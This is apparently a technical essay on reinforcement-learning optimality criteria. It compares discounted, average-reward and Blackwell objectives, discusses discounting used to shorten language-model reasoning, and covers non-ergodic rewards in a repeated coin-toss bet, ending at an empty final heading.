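The robot starts in the yard. It always moves from the yard to the hall after one step, and after each step in the hall it returns to the yard with probability 1/4, whichever mode it uses. In the long run it spends 20% of its time in the yard and 80% in the hall. With γ = 0.9, the scores are as follows.

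| | Always fast | Always careful |
|---|---|---|
| Value from the yard | **7.96** | 7.35 |
| Value from the hall | 5.51 | **8.16** |
| Values weighted by where the robot starts | **7.96** | 7.35 |
| Values weighted by time spent | 6.00 | **8.00** |
| Average reward per step | 0.6 | **0.8** |

Neither policy is best in both places. Randomising between the modes doesn't help, because a higher probability of driving fast always raises the value from the yard and lowers the value from the hall. Of any two policies this network can represent, each has a higher value than the other in some state, so none is optimal under the state-by-state definition. Naik and colleagues argue that this usually happens with function approximation, and that "best representable policy" then has no meaning until someone specifies how much each state counts.

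### Weighting states by the start or by time spent

One obvious choice is to count only the agent's starting states. The robot starts in the yard, so driving fast is better by this measure. Naik and colleagues object that this gives too much weight to the beginning of a task that never ends. An agent may never return to its starting states, and the states it reaches years later may be nothing like them.

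Their alternative weights each state by the fraction of time that the agent spends in it when it follows the policy in question. Call this fraction d(s), write r(s) for the expected reward in state s under the policy, and v(s) for the discounted value. The value of a state is its reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. If the current state has the distribution d, the next state has it too, because d describes the long-run pattern and one more step doesn't change that pattern. Averaging the equation for v(s) over d therefore gives

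Σ d(s)·v(s) = Σ d(s)·r(s) + γ · Σ d(s)·v(s)

and moving the last term to the left gives

(1 − γ) · Σ d(s)·v(s) = Σ d(s)·r(s) = average reward per step

The identity holds whenever 0 ≤ γ < 1. In the table, for example, 6.00 and 8.00 times 0.1 are 0.6 and 0.8. The identity also holds for other ways of discounting, as long as the weights on future steps have a finite sum. If the agent's state already follows the long-run pattern, every future step has the same expected reward, so it doesn't matter how the criterion divides its weight among the steps.

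An algorithm that maximises discounted value in each state doesn't necessarily maximise the average over time, as the two-choice environment shows. With γ = 0.8, left is worth more than right from state 0, but the time-weighted mean over the five states of each loop is 1.0 for left and 2.0 for right. On the right-hand loop, the value of the agent's state climbs from 1.22 to 2.97 as it approaches the large reward. On the left-hand loop, the value drops to 0.61 as soon as the agent has taken its +1. Common algorithms such as Q-learning estimate the value of each action in the current state and take the highest. In state 0 they compare 1.49 with 1.22 and go left, without accounting for how the choice affects which states the agent will be in later. γ can therefore change which policy these algorithms choose, even though it doesn't affect which policy has the highest time-weighted mean.

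Discounted reinforcement learning has an objective when each policy is scored by its expected discounted return from the starting distribution, which is a single number. Dewanto and Gallagher give this as the standard objective of discounted policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's parameters in the direction that raises the score. Maximising it is an optimisation problem by Naik and colleagues' own definition, though they object that it measures the wrong thing. The title of their paper is accurate for the state-by-state definition but too strong for discounting in general.

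The start-weighted objective is also the average reward of a slightly different environment. Suppose that after every step there is a 10% chance that somebody carries the robot back to the yard. Its life then consists of runs with a mean length of ten steps, and each run earns, in expectation, the discounted value from the yard with γ = 0.9. Per step, driving fast earns 0.80 and driving carefully 0.73. Whether to weight by the start or by time spent is therefore partly a factual matter. If something does interrupt the robot and return it to the yard, or if γ stands for the risk that the robot's life ends, the early steps deserve their extra weight. If it works undisturbed for years, the yard is a fifth of its life and careful driving is better. (A designer who insisted on weighting by the start could get the same answer with a γ above 12/13, or about 0.92.)

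### When the average jumps

The average-reward criterion has weaknesses that the robot example does not show. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) point out in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that a policy's average reward need not change continuously with the policy, and that it ignores any return the agent gathers in a finite time.

Both problems appear with another robot, which starts in a corridor and can press a button at each step. Pressing the button in the corridor opens the door to a workshop, where the robot then stays forever. The robot gets no reward in the corridor. In the workshop, it gets a reward of 1 for each step unless it presses the button, in which case it gets 0. The network again can't distinguish the two places, so the robot presses with the same probability ε in both.

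For every ε above zero, the robot eventually reaches the workshop and averages 1 − ε. At ε = 0 it stays in the corridor and averages 0. Any positive ε can be improved on by a smaller positive one, so no policy is optimal by this measure. A robot that presses once in a million steps has a nearly perfect average, but it waits a million steps on average before it earns anything. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return from the corridor changes smoothly with ε and is highest at ε = 1/11.

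Naik and colleagues conclude that under the average-reward criterion an optimal representable policy always exists. They assume that an agent following a given policy settles into the same long-run pattern wherever it starts. The policy that never presses the button violates this assumption because it keeps the robot in whichever place it starts. Without the assumption, even the average reward can depend on the starting state. Naik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Continuing Problems Using Average Reward*, describes a policy that earns +1 per step forever from one set of states and −1 per step from another. Someone then still has to choose weights for the starting states. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that checking whether every policy in an environment settles into a single pattern is NP-hard, even when the environment is fully known.

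Maximising average reward is therefore best justified when an agent can recover from anything it does and will run for much longer than recovery takes. Average reward may fail to distinguish policies that the owner would rank very differently when a mistake can be permanent or a delay very long.

### Learning with an average instead of a discount

An algorithm can learn to maximise the average without knowing it in advance. Differential Q-learning, which Naik's thesis presents, keeps an estimate g of the average reward and an estimate Q(s, a) of how good each action is relative to that average. After each step from state s to state s′ with reward r, it computes the error

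δ = r − g + (highest Q in s′) − Q(s, a)

The algorithm adds small multiples of δ to both Q(s, a) and g, raising them if the step went better than the estimates implied (δ is positive) and lowering them if it went worse (δ is negative). In environments small enough for a table of Q values, this provably converges to the best average as long as the agent can get from any state to any other. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 monograph, describes significant recent progress in the wider theory of learning with averages, but treats it as a direction for further research because many fundamental statistical questions are still open.

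Subtracting the average also helps algorithms that discount. In the workshop from the first section, where the best policy averages 4 per day, the values at γ = 0.9 were 40.8 for a good machine and 35.8 for a worn one. Both values include a constant 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40, which has no bearing on what to do. At γ = 0.99 the values are 400.8 and 395.8. The difference that matters is still 5, but a network now has to learn it on top of a constant of 400. Naik proposes "reward centering", which subtracts an estimate of the average from every reward before the discounted algorithm uses it. This removes the constant, and in the thesis's experiments on fairly small problems, performance no longer fell as γ approached 1. At γ = 1, Q-learning with centred rewards is the same algorithm as Differential Q-learning.

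A designer can also use these relative values to change the reward so that the discounted and average criteria agree. Let h(s) be the relative value of state s under the policy with the best average, g. If the designer adds (1 − γ) times the expected h of the next state to every reward, then h(s) + g/(1 − γ) solves the discounted Bellman equation, and the actions that maximise it also maximise the average. In the two-choice environment with γ = 0.8, right then has a value of 2.0 from state 0 and left has a value of 0.5. But the designer must solve the average-reward problem to find h, and after that no longer needs the new reward.

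### Training on one score and reporting another

In *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers train most leading algorithms on discounted return but judge them by undiscounted total or average reward. Dewanto and Gallagher add that the test runs usually have a fixed length. If researchers meant γ = 0.99 as the chance of surviving each step, they would end each run at random, after 100 steps on average. In the two-choice environment, an agent trained with γ = 0.8 could learn the optimal policy for its discounted objective and still get only half the maximum undiscounted score.

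Adamczyk and colleagues show how much this can matter on Swimmer, a simulated snake-like robot that earns reward for moving forward. In tests with 30 training runs per setting, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a popular algorithm that adds a bonus for keeping the policy random, did badly with its default γ of 0.99. Careful tuning of γ let it solve the task, but its performance remained very sensitive to the value chosen. They then built a version of SAC that maximises average reward and compared it with three earlier average-reward algorithms on six simulated robots, with 20 runs each. The new version learned fastest and finished with the best scores, while the earlier algorithms made no meaningful progress on some of the harder robots.

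This main comparison is between average-reward algorithms, so it provides little evidence about discounting. The Swimmer result supports the narrower conclusion that using the average removes one parameter that is hard to set, though others remain. Some of these robots can fall over, which ends the run, and the algorithm needs a penalty for falling before it can treat the restart as part of one continuing task. Adamczyk and colleagues set the penalty from the average of recent rewards and say that even defining the best penalty is an open question. Their algorithm also keeps SAC's bonus for randomness during training, so it too maximises something slightly different from the score they report. Earlier studies compared the criteria directly on simulated robots, and *EVAL* (2025), which presents another average-reward algorithm, summarises them as favouring the average.

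Descause (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation in Continuing Tasks*, investigated why the average-reward criterion sometimes does better. The three tasks included assigning customers of different priority to ten servers, with more than ten million possible states, and running a factory with five products. Descause trained agents under both criteria with approximators of different sizes and scored all of them by average reward. The average-reward criterion had a clear advantage with simple approximators such as linear models, but the two were about equal with large enough neural networks. Tests on tasks in which the agent couldn't tell some states apart suggested that the advantage did not come from states having to share an action, even though simple approximators merge more states. More likely, values measured relative to an average form a simpler function, which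 a small model can fit more easily. On this evidence, the practical advantage comes more from easier learning than from a better-defined goal.

In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) describe a larger test they ran at Meta. They trained five standard discounted algorithms on 21 tasks without a natural end, 15 with simulated robots and six based on Atari games, and scored each algorithm by its reward per step. All the algorithms did poorly when γ was large. They also did poorly when the researchers added the same constant to every reward, even though this doesn't change which policy is best in an endless task. Reward centring improved every algorithm they tested and made it insensitive to the added constant. Performance still declined as γ approached 1, though much less sharply, so the more encouraging result in Naik's thesis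 doesn't fully hold for larger tasks.

Some of the difficulty had nothing to do with the criterion. Five of the robot tasks never reset the robot to its starting position. When Wan and colleagues added rare random resets, SAC's final reward rate improved by 1,384% on Swimmer and by 201% on a task in which a humanoid has to stand up. Without resets, the humanoid stayed stuck in a bad position, and an agent that explores too little will do badly under either criterion. On Swimmer, the number recording the robot's angle could also grow without limit, so the agent kept receiving new numbers for postures it already knew. Converting the angle to a value within one full turn improved three of the four algorithms several times over. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) likewise finds that SAC performs poorly without resets even when it subtracts an estimate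 of the average reward.

Wan and colleagues also show that an agent's behaviour depends on whether rewards after a fall count. In the usual version of the walking tasks, a fall ends the run and the agent gets no further reward, so it learns to put avoiding falls above almost everything else. In the continuing version, the agent loses 10 points for a fall and the robot starts again. When the researchers tested both groups of agents on the continuing version, those trained on it fell more often but received more reward per step than those trained on the usual version. Raising the penalty reduced the number of falls and sometimes increased the total reward, which suggests that the penalty helps the agent learn as well as defining how bad a fall is.

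Average-reward methods have their own technical problem with neural networks. Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, compare two ways of computing the error δ. One subtracts the old prediction from the new target, as in the formula above. The other measures how far the prediction moved after the update and divides by the step size. With a table the two are always equal. With a linear model, the second is the first multiplied by the squared length of the vector that describes the state and action, and with neural networks the relation is more complicated. In tests on a pendulum and on the Atari game Breakout, the gap was larger for larger and more nonlinear models, and it shrank as learning converged. The difference often doesn't matter for a discounted algorithm, but it does for an average-reward algorithm that uses δ to update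 g, because an error in g enters every later reward. Rojas and Lee report that the choice of δ can affect how well such algorithms perform.

Average reward does not depend on what happens in any finite stretch of time, which suits some goals. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, study instructions such as "keep returning to the charging station forever", which no finite period of bad behaviour can permanently violate. They use a small automaton that tracks progress to translate each instruction into rewards, and train the agent with Differential Q-learning in a single run without resets. In this setting, their method was more effective than the competing methods based on discounting. It can also handle a secondary goal by finding the highest average reward among the policies most likely to satisfy the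 instruction.

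## Two policies with the same average: long and short correct answers

Suppose one policy loses 100 at its first step and then earns 1 per step forever, while another earns 1 per step from the start. After h steps, the first has averaged 1 − 101/h and the second has averaged 1. The difference shrinks to zero as h grows, so both have a long-run average of 1 and the average-reward criterion ranks them equally, even though the second policy's total reward is always 101 higher.

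A discounted sum distinguishes the two policies, since the second policy's sum is exactly 101 higher for every γ below 1. But an artificial γ can also make an agent give up half its average reward, as happened in the choice between a small early reward and a larger late one. Several criteria avoid both problems by ranking policies by their long-run average first and using everything else only to break ties.

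### Breaking ties in order

The bias of a policy is the total by which its rewards exceed or fall short of its own average g:

the limit, as h grows without bound, of E[(r₀ − g) + (r₁ − g) + … + (rₕ₋₁ − g)]

The policy that always earns 1 has a bias of 0, and the one that first loses 100 has a bias of −101. A policy is bias optimal if it has the highest bias among the policies with the highest average.

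*Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Schneckenreither, 2020) gives an example with two loops. The rewards are 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on in the first loop and 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on in the second, so both average 1. The running surplus over that average alternates between 1 and 0 in the first loop and between −1 and 0 in the second. Because the surplus doesn't converge in either loop, the bias is its long-run mean, which is 0.5 for the first loop and −0.5 for the second. The first loop is better because each reward of 2 arrives one step earlier.

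Two policies can also have the same bias. Suppose a task ends after at most two steps, and one policy receives a reward of 2 on the first step while another receives 1 on each of the two steps. Both average zero over unlimited time, and both have a bias of 2. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that, in a task that is sure to end, comparing biases amounts to comparing expected total rewards, which don't depend on when the rewards arrive.

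A series expansion of the discounted value shows how the criteria fit together. Write ρ = (1 − γ)/γ for the interest rate that corresponds to γ, so that ρ approaches 0 as γ approaches 1. In a finite MDP, the value V of a policy from a given state satisfies, for small enough ρ,

γV = g/ρ + b + c₁ρ + c₂ρ² + …

where b is the bias, and c₁, c₂ and so on are further numbers that don't depend on γ. When ρ is tiny, any difference in g outweighs every difference in b, and any difference in b outweighs every difference in c₁. Comparing two policies for γ close to 1 is therefore like putting two words in alphabetical order, where only the first letter that differs matters.

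| Rewards of the two policies | Average g | Bias b | Next term c₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, … and −100, 1, 1, … | 1 and 1 | **0** and −101 | not needed |
| 2, 0, 2, 0, … and 0, 2, 0, 2, … | 1 and 1 | **0.5** and −0.5 | not needed |
| 2, then nothing, and 1, 1, then nothing | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 | **−2** and −3 |

In 1969 Arthur Veinott turned this order into a family of criteria. A policy with value V∗ is n-discount optimal if, for every other policy and every starting state,

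the limit, as γ approaches 1, of (V∗ − V)/(1 − γ)ⁿ is at least 0

The family starts at n = −1, which is average optimality. Dividing by (1 − γ)⁻¹ means multiplying by 1 − γ, and −101 · (1 − γ) goes to zero as γ approaches 1, so the policy that first loses 100 passes. It fails at n = 0, which is bias optimality, because the difference stays at −101. The policy that receives 1 and 1 falls short of the other by 1 − γ, so it passes at n = 0 but fails at n = 1, where the limit is −1. Each increase in n can only remove policies that passed at the previous value.

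A Blackwell optimal policy, which is optimal for every γ sufficiently close to 1, is n-discount optimal for every n. Veinott showed that checking n up to the number of states is enough to establish Blackwell optimality. Every finite MDP has such a policy, and Grand-Clément and Petrik outline the proof. The difference between two policies' discounted values is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so unless it is always zero, it can change sign only finitely often. There are also finitely many deterministic policies, so their ranking stops changing once γ is close enough to 1.

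### Accuracy first, then length

Many language models write out their reasoning before giving a final answer. Reinforcement learning can make this reasoning longer, and every extra token (a word or part of a word) takes computing time. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a problem of breaking ties. The state is the text so far, an action adds a token, and a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected return is the model's accuracy on its first attempt, and a correct answer scores 1 whether it takes 100 tokens or 1,000.

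With discounting, a correct answer that ends at step τ scores γ to the power τ − 1. Let p be a policy's accuracy, L the mean length of its correct answers, and ε = 1 − γ. Since γ to the power τ − 1 is about 1 − ε(τ − 1) when ε is small, the expected discounted return is approximately

p · [1 − ε(L − 1)]

with an error of at most a constant times ε², where the constant depends only on the maximum length. If one policy is more accurate than another, the difference in p stays the same as ε shrinks, while everything that involves length goes to zero. For γ close enough to 1, the more accurate policy wins however long its answers are. If two policies are equally accurate, the one with the smaller L wins. In the expansion above, g is zero, b is p and c₁ is −pL, so accuracy followed by length is Veinott's order applied to this task. Ayoub and colleagues prove that every Blackwell optimal policy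 has this property, even when the agent can choose only from a restricted set of policies, as a neural network must.

L covers only correct answers. A wrong answer scores zero at any length, so the criterion doesn't reward a model for keeping failed attempts short. Two policies with the same accuracy and the same L can also score differently, although one corollary in the paper implies that they can't. Suppose two policies have the same accuracy p. If one's correct answers always end at step 2 and the other's end at step 1 or step 3 with equal probability, the second scores higher by p(1 − γ)²/2.

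The paper's example with three policies shows what happens when γ is too low. Policies A and B are always correct. A answers at step 3 with probability 0.8 and at step 4 with probability 0.2, while B answers at each of those steps with probability, say, 0.5. Policy C always answers at step 2 and is correct 90% of the time.

| Policy | Accuracy | Mean steps | Score, γ = 0.9 | Score, γ = 0.95 | Score, γ = 1 |
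|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 3.2 | 0.794 | **0.893** | **1** |
| B | 100% | 3.5 | 0.770 | 0.880 | **1** |
| C | 90% | 2 | **0.810** | 0.855 | 0.9 |

Without discounting, A and B have the same expected return, but A's is higher for any γ below 1. A's return is higher than C's only if 0.8γ² + 0.2γ³ > 0.9γ, which requires γ above 0.9155. Below that, C has the higher return despite being less accurate, because it is quicker.

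Giving accuracy absolute priority over length violates the continuity axiom, so no expected return can rank all gambles this way. A fixed discount factor γ sets an exchange rate between accuracy and length, which agrees with absolute priority only when the policies differ enough in accuracy. Many users would prefer an exchange rate, since they wouldn't wait for 10,000 extra tokens to gain a hundredth of a percentage point in accuracy.

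### Shorter reasoning in practice

In training, Ayoub and colleagues multiply the reward for a correct answer by γ to the power K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens. The text so far determines K, so this is an ordinary Markov reward, and the model maximises the expected total reward without further discounting. The preference for short answers can therefore be part of the reward instead of the criterion.

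The paper treats discounting as equivalent to subtracting a small fixed amount from the reward for each token. Both methods put accuracy first when the penalty is small enough. However, a per-token penalty also applies to wrong answers, so it encourages a model to give up early on a problem it can't solve, which discounting doesn't do.

Discounting every token of the response lowered accuracy on one test by 0.5% to 1%. The model sometimes left out formatting tags that the checking program needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers. Ayoub and colleagues therefore discounted only the reasoning tokens and left a separate reward for correct formatting undiscounted. They also added a KL penalty for moving away from a recent copy of the model, because a model that changes too fast can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason.

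They trained four models with and without discounting, using GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same question. They trained and tested the two smaller models on GSM8K (grade-school problems) and MATH (harder ones). They trained the two larger models on a separate collection of mathematics problems and tested them on four other benchmarks.

| Model | Test | Accuracy without → with discounting | Mean tokens without → with |
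|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1% → 91.1% | 218 → 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% → 81.1% | 125 → 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8% → 64.6% | 491 → 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5% → 24.8% | 328 → 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0% → 61.0% | 1,134 → 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0% → 19.3% | 1,264 → 800 |
| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5% → 29.9% | 554 → 318 |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9% → 35.7% | 1,060 → 708 |
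| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0% → 59.5% | 737 → 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0% → 10.7% | 891 → 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.2% → 27.4% | 522 → 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.1% → 34.8% | 798 → 684 |

Responses became 13% to 43% shorter, and accuracy never fell by more than about 1.2 percentage points. This is good evidence that much of the original reasoning was unnecessary for these models, although they are small and their answers are short by current standards.

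The large gains in accuracy are less certain. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so the rise for Phi-4 amounts to 1.6 more correct answers per run. Discounted models also write less, so where this mattered, Ayoub and colleagues evened out the amount of training text by giving the discounted models more attempts per question or the others fewer. The extra attempts may have contributed to the gains. The theorem can't explain them, because a discount can't improve on a policy that is already the most accurate available. Ayoub and colleagues leave open whether shorter reasoning carries over better to new problems.

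For each case, Ayoub and colleagues reported only the discount setting that gave the shortest responses among those that matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training. In a further test with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, lowering γ reliably shortened responses but could also reduce accuracy.

### Why the threshold is hard to know

The Blackwell threshold is the smallest discount factor above which every discounted-optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal. In the example with policies A, B and C it is 0.9155. For language models it can be much closer to 1, because each token is a step. Suppose one policy is 91% accurate and uses 220 tokens, and another is 90% accurate and uses 170. The more accurate policy has the higher discounted reward only if γ is above about 0.9998. At γ = 0.999, a correct answer earns a discounted reward of 0.82 after 200 reasoning tokens but only 0.02 after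 4,000, so the model would get almost no reward for solving a problem that needs long reasoning. The threshold depends on how much more accurate the best policy is than the alternatives and how many more tokens it uses, which nobody knows before training.

Trying a few values of γ may not show which policy is Blackwell optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik describe an agent that chooses once between three reward sequences: 1 immediately; 0, 6, −8; or 0, 8/3, −16/9. The first is best for γ below 1/4, the second between 1/4 and 1/2, and the first again from 1/2 upwards. At exactly 3/4 the third ties with the first, so an algorithm might return it even though it isn't Blackwell optimal. The threshold is therefore 3/4, although the first sequence, which is Blackwell optimal, is already optimal from 1/2. They also prove that, for any list of values of γ, there is an MDP with two policies in which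 the optimal policy switches at exactly those values. An optimal policy that stays the same when γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99 may still change at 0.999.

Ayoub and colleagues recommend finding γ by bisection, repeatedly halving the range of values that might work. But accuracy can fall and then recover as γ is lowered, which bisection assumes doesn't happen. Suppose one policy is always correct, finishing at step 1 with probability 0.3 and at step 21 otherwise, and another is correct 90% of the time, always finishing at step 3. The fully accurate policy has the higher expected discounted reward when γ is near 1, the lower at 0.9, and the higher again at 0.5.

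### How close to 1 is close enough

If the designer knows the size of the problem, a theorem can give a γ that is certain to be high enough. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, give the tightest such bounds in the literature. They assume S states, whole-number rewards between −W and W, and transition probabilities that are all multiples of 1/M. If ρ is the interest rate at the Blackwell threshold, then

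1/ρ ≤ 4 · W · M^(S−1) · (the largest binomial coefficient of S + 1)

The workshop from the first section has two states, W = 5 and M = 5, so 1/ρ is at most 300 and any γ above 300/301, or about 0.997, is high enough. An earlier bound by Grand-Clément and Petrik would require γ to be within about 10⁻²⁰ of 1. The actual threshold is 5/9, because servicing a worn machine is better for every γ above that. Such bounds have to hold for the worst problem of a given size, so they can be much higher than a particular problem requires.

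With random transitions, the bound grows exponentially with the number of states, and Allamigeon and colleagues show that some problems need a γ that close to 1. In a version of their example with 21 states, an agent can wait on the ground for a reward of 0 or start climbing a ladder for a reward of −1. It must win 20 coin tosses in a row to reach the top, where it receives a reward of 1 per step forever, and any loss sends it back to the ground. Climbing has an average reward of 1 and waiting an average of 0, but a discounted agent climbs only if 1 − γ is below about one in a million, so at γ = 0.999 it waits forever.

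The Blackwell optimal policy may not be the right one here. The agent needs about 2.1 million steps on average to reach the top and loses about a million in reward on the way, so if it will run for only 100,000 steps, it should wait.

In deterministic problems, where M = 1, the highest average is much easier to guarantee. Allamigeon and colleagues show that 1/ρ is then at most 4W · (S + 1)S(S − 1)/6, which grows with the cube of the number of states. For 21 states and W = 1 this is 6,160, so γ = 0.9999 is enough. The bound for bias optimality grows with the fourth power. Full Blackwell optimality can require γ to be even closer to 1. For a fixed W, 1/ρ grows at most like the exponential of a constant times √S · log S. In some problems it grows at least like the exponential of a constant times the cube root of S · log S, which is faster than any power of S. Nobody has closed the gap between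 these upper and lower bounds.

The usual advice to set γ close to 1 therefore doesn't give a value that is safe for every problem. In a small deterministic problem where only the average matters, 0.9999 may be guaranteed to work, but no fixed value works for all problems with random transitions. A designer who doesn't know the transition probabilities can't calculate a bound. Writing text is deterministic, since each token is added to the end, but the states are all the texts a model could write. Ayoub and colleagues derive a bound of this type for language models, but there are too many states for it to be useful in choosing γ.

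Raising γ also increases the amount of data some learning methods need. Allamigeon and colleagues note that this amount grows with the cube of 1/(1 − γ), so going from 0.99 to 0.999 can multiply it by 1,000. This matters less if the designer knows the whole MDP. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that linear programming can then find a Blackwell optimal policy in polynomial time even with their extreme γ, because the number of digits in that γ grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

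A γ that is too close to 1 can also make the later tie-breakers too small to detect. At γ = 0.999999, saving 50 tokens raises the score of a correct answer by only 0.00005. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that, because computer arithmetic has limited precision, an agent may get the average and the bias right but miss the tie-breakers after them.

Schneckenreither's algorithm uses two discount factors. It estimates the average reward separately, compares actions using a discount factor at or near 1, and breaks near-ties with a lower one. In the two-loop example, an agent on the better loop could go round the other loop once without changing its average or its bias. With γ = 0.999, the learned values of staying and taking the detour differ by only 0.001, but with γ = 0.8 they differ by 0.41, so the agent stays on the better loop. For any given MDP, some setting of the two discount factors and the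 near-tie tolerance makes the algorithm Blackwell optimal if its value estimates are correct, but the designer has to find that setting.

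## A repeated bet that grows on average and ruins almost every player

The discounted, average-reward and Blackwell criteria weight the time steps of a trajectory differently, but all use the expected value over trajectories. In some games, almost no trajectory has a total reward close to the expected value. Suppose a player starts with 100 and tosses a fair coin every round. Heads adds 50% to the player's wealth and tails removes 40%. The reward for a round is the change in wealth, so the rewards add up to the player's total profit.

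On average, a round multiplies wealth by (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so expected wealth after T rounds is 100 · 1.05ᵀ. But one head and one tail, in either order, multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. A player who gets equal numbers of heads and tails therefore ends with the same wealth as if every round had multiplied it by √0.9, or about 0.949.

After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their mean is 110.25, although three of the four results are losses. After 100 rounds, mean wealth is about 13,150 and median wealth is about 0.52. Roughly half of the mean comes from trajectories with at least 72 heads, which together have a probability of about 1 in 160,000. A player needs about 56% heads to break even. The chance of getting that many is 14% over 100 rounds and about 1 in 7,000 over 1,000 rounds.

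Ole Peters used this coin toss in *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019) to argue that economists wrongly treat an average over possible outcomes as what one person experiences over time.

### How much to bet

If the player can bet a fraction F of their wealth each round and keep the rest, their wealth grows by an expected factor of 1 + 0.05F per round. This is highest at F = 1, so a player who maximises expected wealth bets everything every round.

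To find the fraction that grows fastest in the long run, take logarithms. Final wealth is the starting wealth multiplied by one factor per round, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per round. By the law of large numbers, the average of these terms converges, with probability 1, to its expected value

g(F) = ½ ln(1 + 0.5F) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4F)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.5/(1 + 0.5F) = 0.4/(1 − 0.4F), so F = 0.25. Heads then multiplies wealth by 1.125 and tails by 0.9, so the typical factor is √(1.125 × 0.9), or about 1.006.

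The rule of maximising the expected logarithm of wealth is called the Kelly criterion. John Kelly proposed it in 1956 for a gambler who bets on a long series of horse races. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* explains that a gambler who instead maximises expected wealth bets everything on one horse in each race, and has nothing left the first time a chosen horse loses.

| Fraction bet | Expected factor | Typical factor | Median wealth after 1,000 rounds | Chance of ending below 100 |
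|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 1.006 | 1.005 | 10,600 | 0.4% |
| 1/4 | 1.013 | **1.006** | **49,800** | 4% |
| 1/2 | 1.025 | 1 | 100 | 49% |
| All | **1.05** | 0.949 | about 10⁻²¹ | 99.99% |

Every increase in the bet raises expected wealth, but above one half the player's wealth shrinks in the long run.

None of the standard ways of adding up rewards prevents this. For any finite number of rounds, betting everything gives the highest expected total. The expected discounted sum can be infinite because the rewards have no upper limit. With γ = 0.99, it is infinite for any fraction F above about a fifth. The expected profit per round, which the average-reward criterion uses, grows without bound for every positive F, and grows fastest for F = 1.

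### Ergodic rewards and ergodic Markov chains

An ensemble average is the mean over many parallel trajectories at one time, and a time average is the mean along one long trajectory. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) call rewards ergodic if, with probability 1, the average reward along a single infinite trajectory equals the expected reward at every time step.

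The rewards in the coin toss aren't ergodic. If the player bets everything each round, the expected reward is 5 in the first round and grows by 5% each round after that. Along almost every trajectory, the player eventually loses nearly all of the initial 100 but can't lose more than that, so the average reward per round goes to zero.

Researchers in reinforcement learning more often use "ergodic" for a Markov chain, which is what an MDP becomes once the policy is fixed. A finite chain is ergodic if it can get from every state to every other and doesn't visit its states in a fixed cycle. This depends only on how the agent moves between states, not on the rewards. If an agent never leaves its starting state but every state gives a reward of 1 per step, the rewards are ergodic even though the chain isn't.

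In the other direction, Baumann and colleagues prove that a finite ergodic chain produces ergodic rewards if the reward depends only on the transition and the starting state follows the chain's long-run distribution. If the agent starts somewhere else, the two averages still agree in the limit. For example, an agent might move at random between a room worth +1 and a room worth −1. Its total reward can drift arbitrarily far from zero, but its average reward per step converges to zero, which is also the long-run expected reward. (An earlier paper by several of the same researchers wrongly gives this as a case where the averages differ.)

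The theorem and the earlier sections' results about finite MDPs don't apply to the coin toss because each reward depends on the player's wealth. If the state leaves wealth out, the reward isn't Markov. If the state includes it, there are infinitely many states and wealth never settles into a long-run distribution.

Besides infinite wealth, Baumann and colleagues list other sources of non-ergodic rewards: environments that change over time, environments with separate parts that the agent can't travel between, and states from which the agent can't recover.

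### What a standard algorithm learns

A learning algorithm trains on only a finite number of games, so it might not learn to bet everything even if doing so would maximise its objective. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, tested this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm, using its default settings. They trained the agent for 100,000 episodes, letting it choose F each round, then ran the learned policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds each.

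They trained a second agent whose reward was the change in the logarithm of wealth. These rewards add up to the logarithm of final wealth minus the logarithm of initial wealth, so betting a quarter now gives the highest expected return. In this case, changing the reward removes the disagreement without changing the criterion.

| Reward in training | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
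| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in the logarithm of wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Change in a transformation learned from data | 17,517 | 956,884 |

The first agent lost nearly everything in a typical run. Its mean was also lower than the second agent's, although it was supposed to maximise the mean. Its mean was low because 100 runs are too few to include the rare trajectories that produce most of the expected value. When Baumann and colleagues ran the first policy a million times, its mean rose to about 48,010.

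Neither agent found the best policy for its own objective. The first lost about 1.3% per round in a typical run, while an agent that bet everything would have lost about 5%. The second had a median of 5,645, well below the 49,800 that the Kelly fraction gives. The second agent's median and mean are both consistent with betting about a tenth of its wealth. Baumann and colleagues also report that results vary between training runs, and that agents with a transformed reward sometimes got stuck at betting nothing.

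### When nobody knows the right transformation

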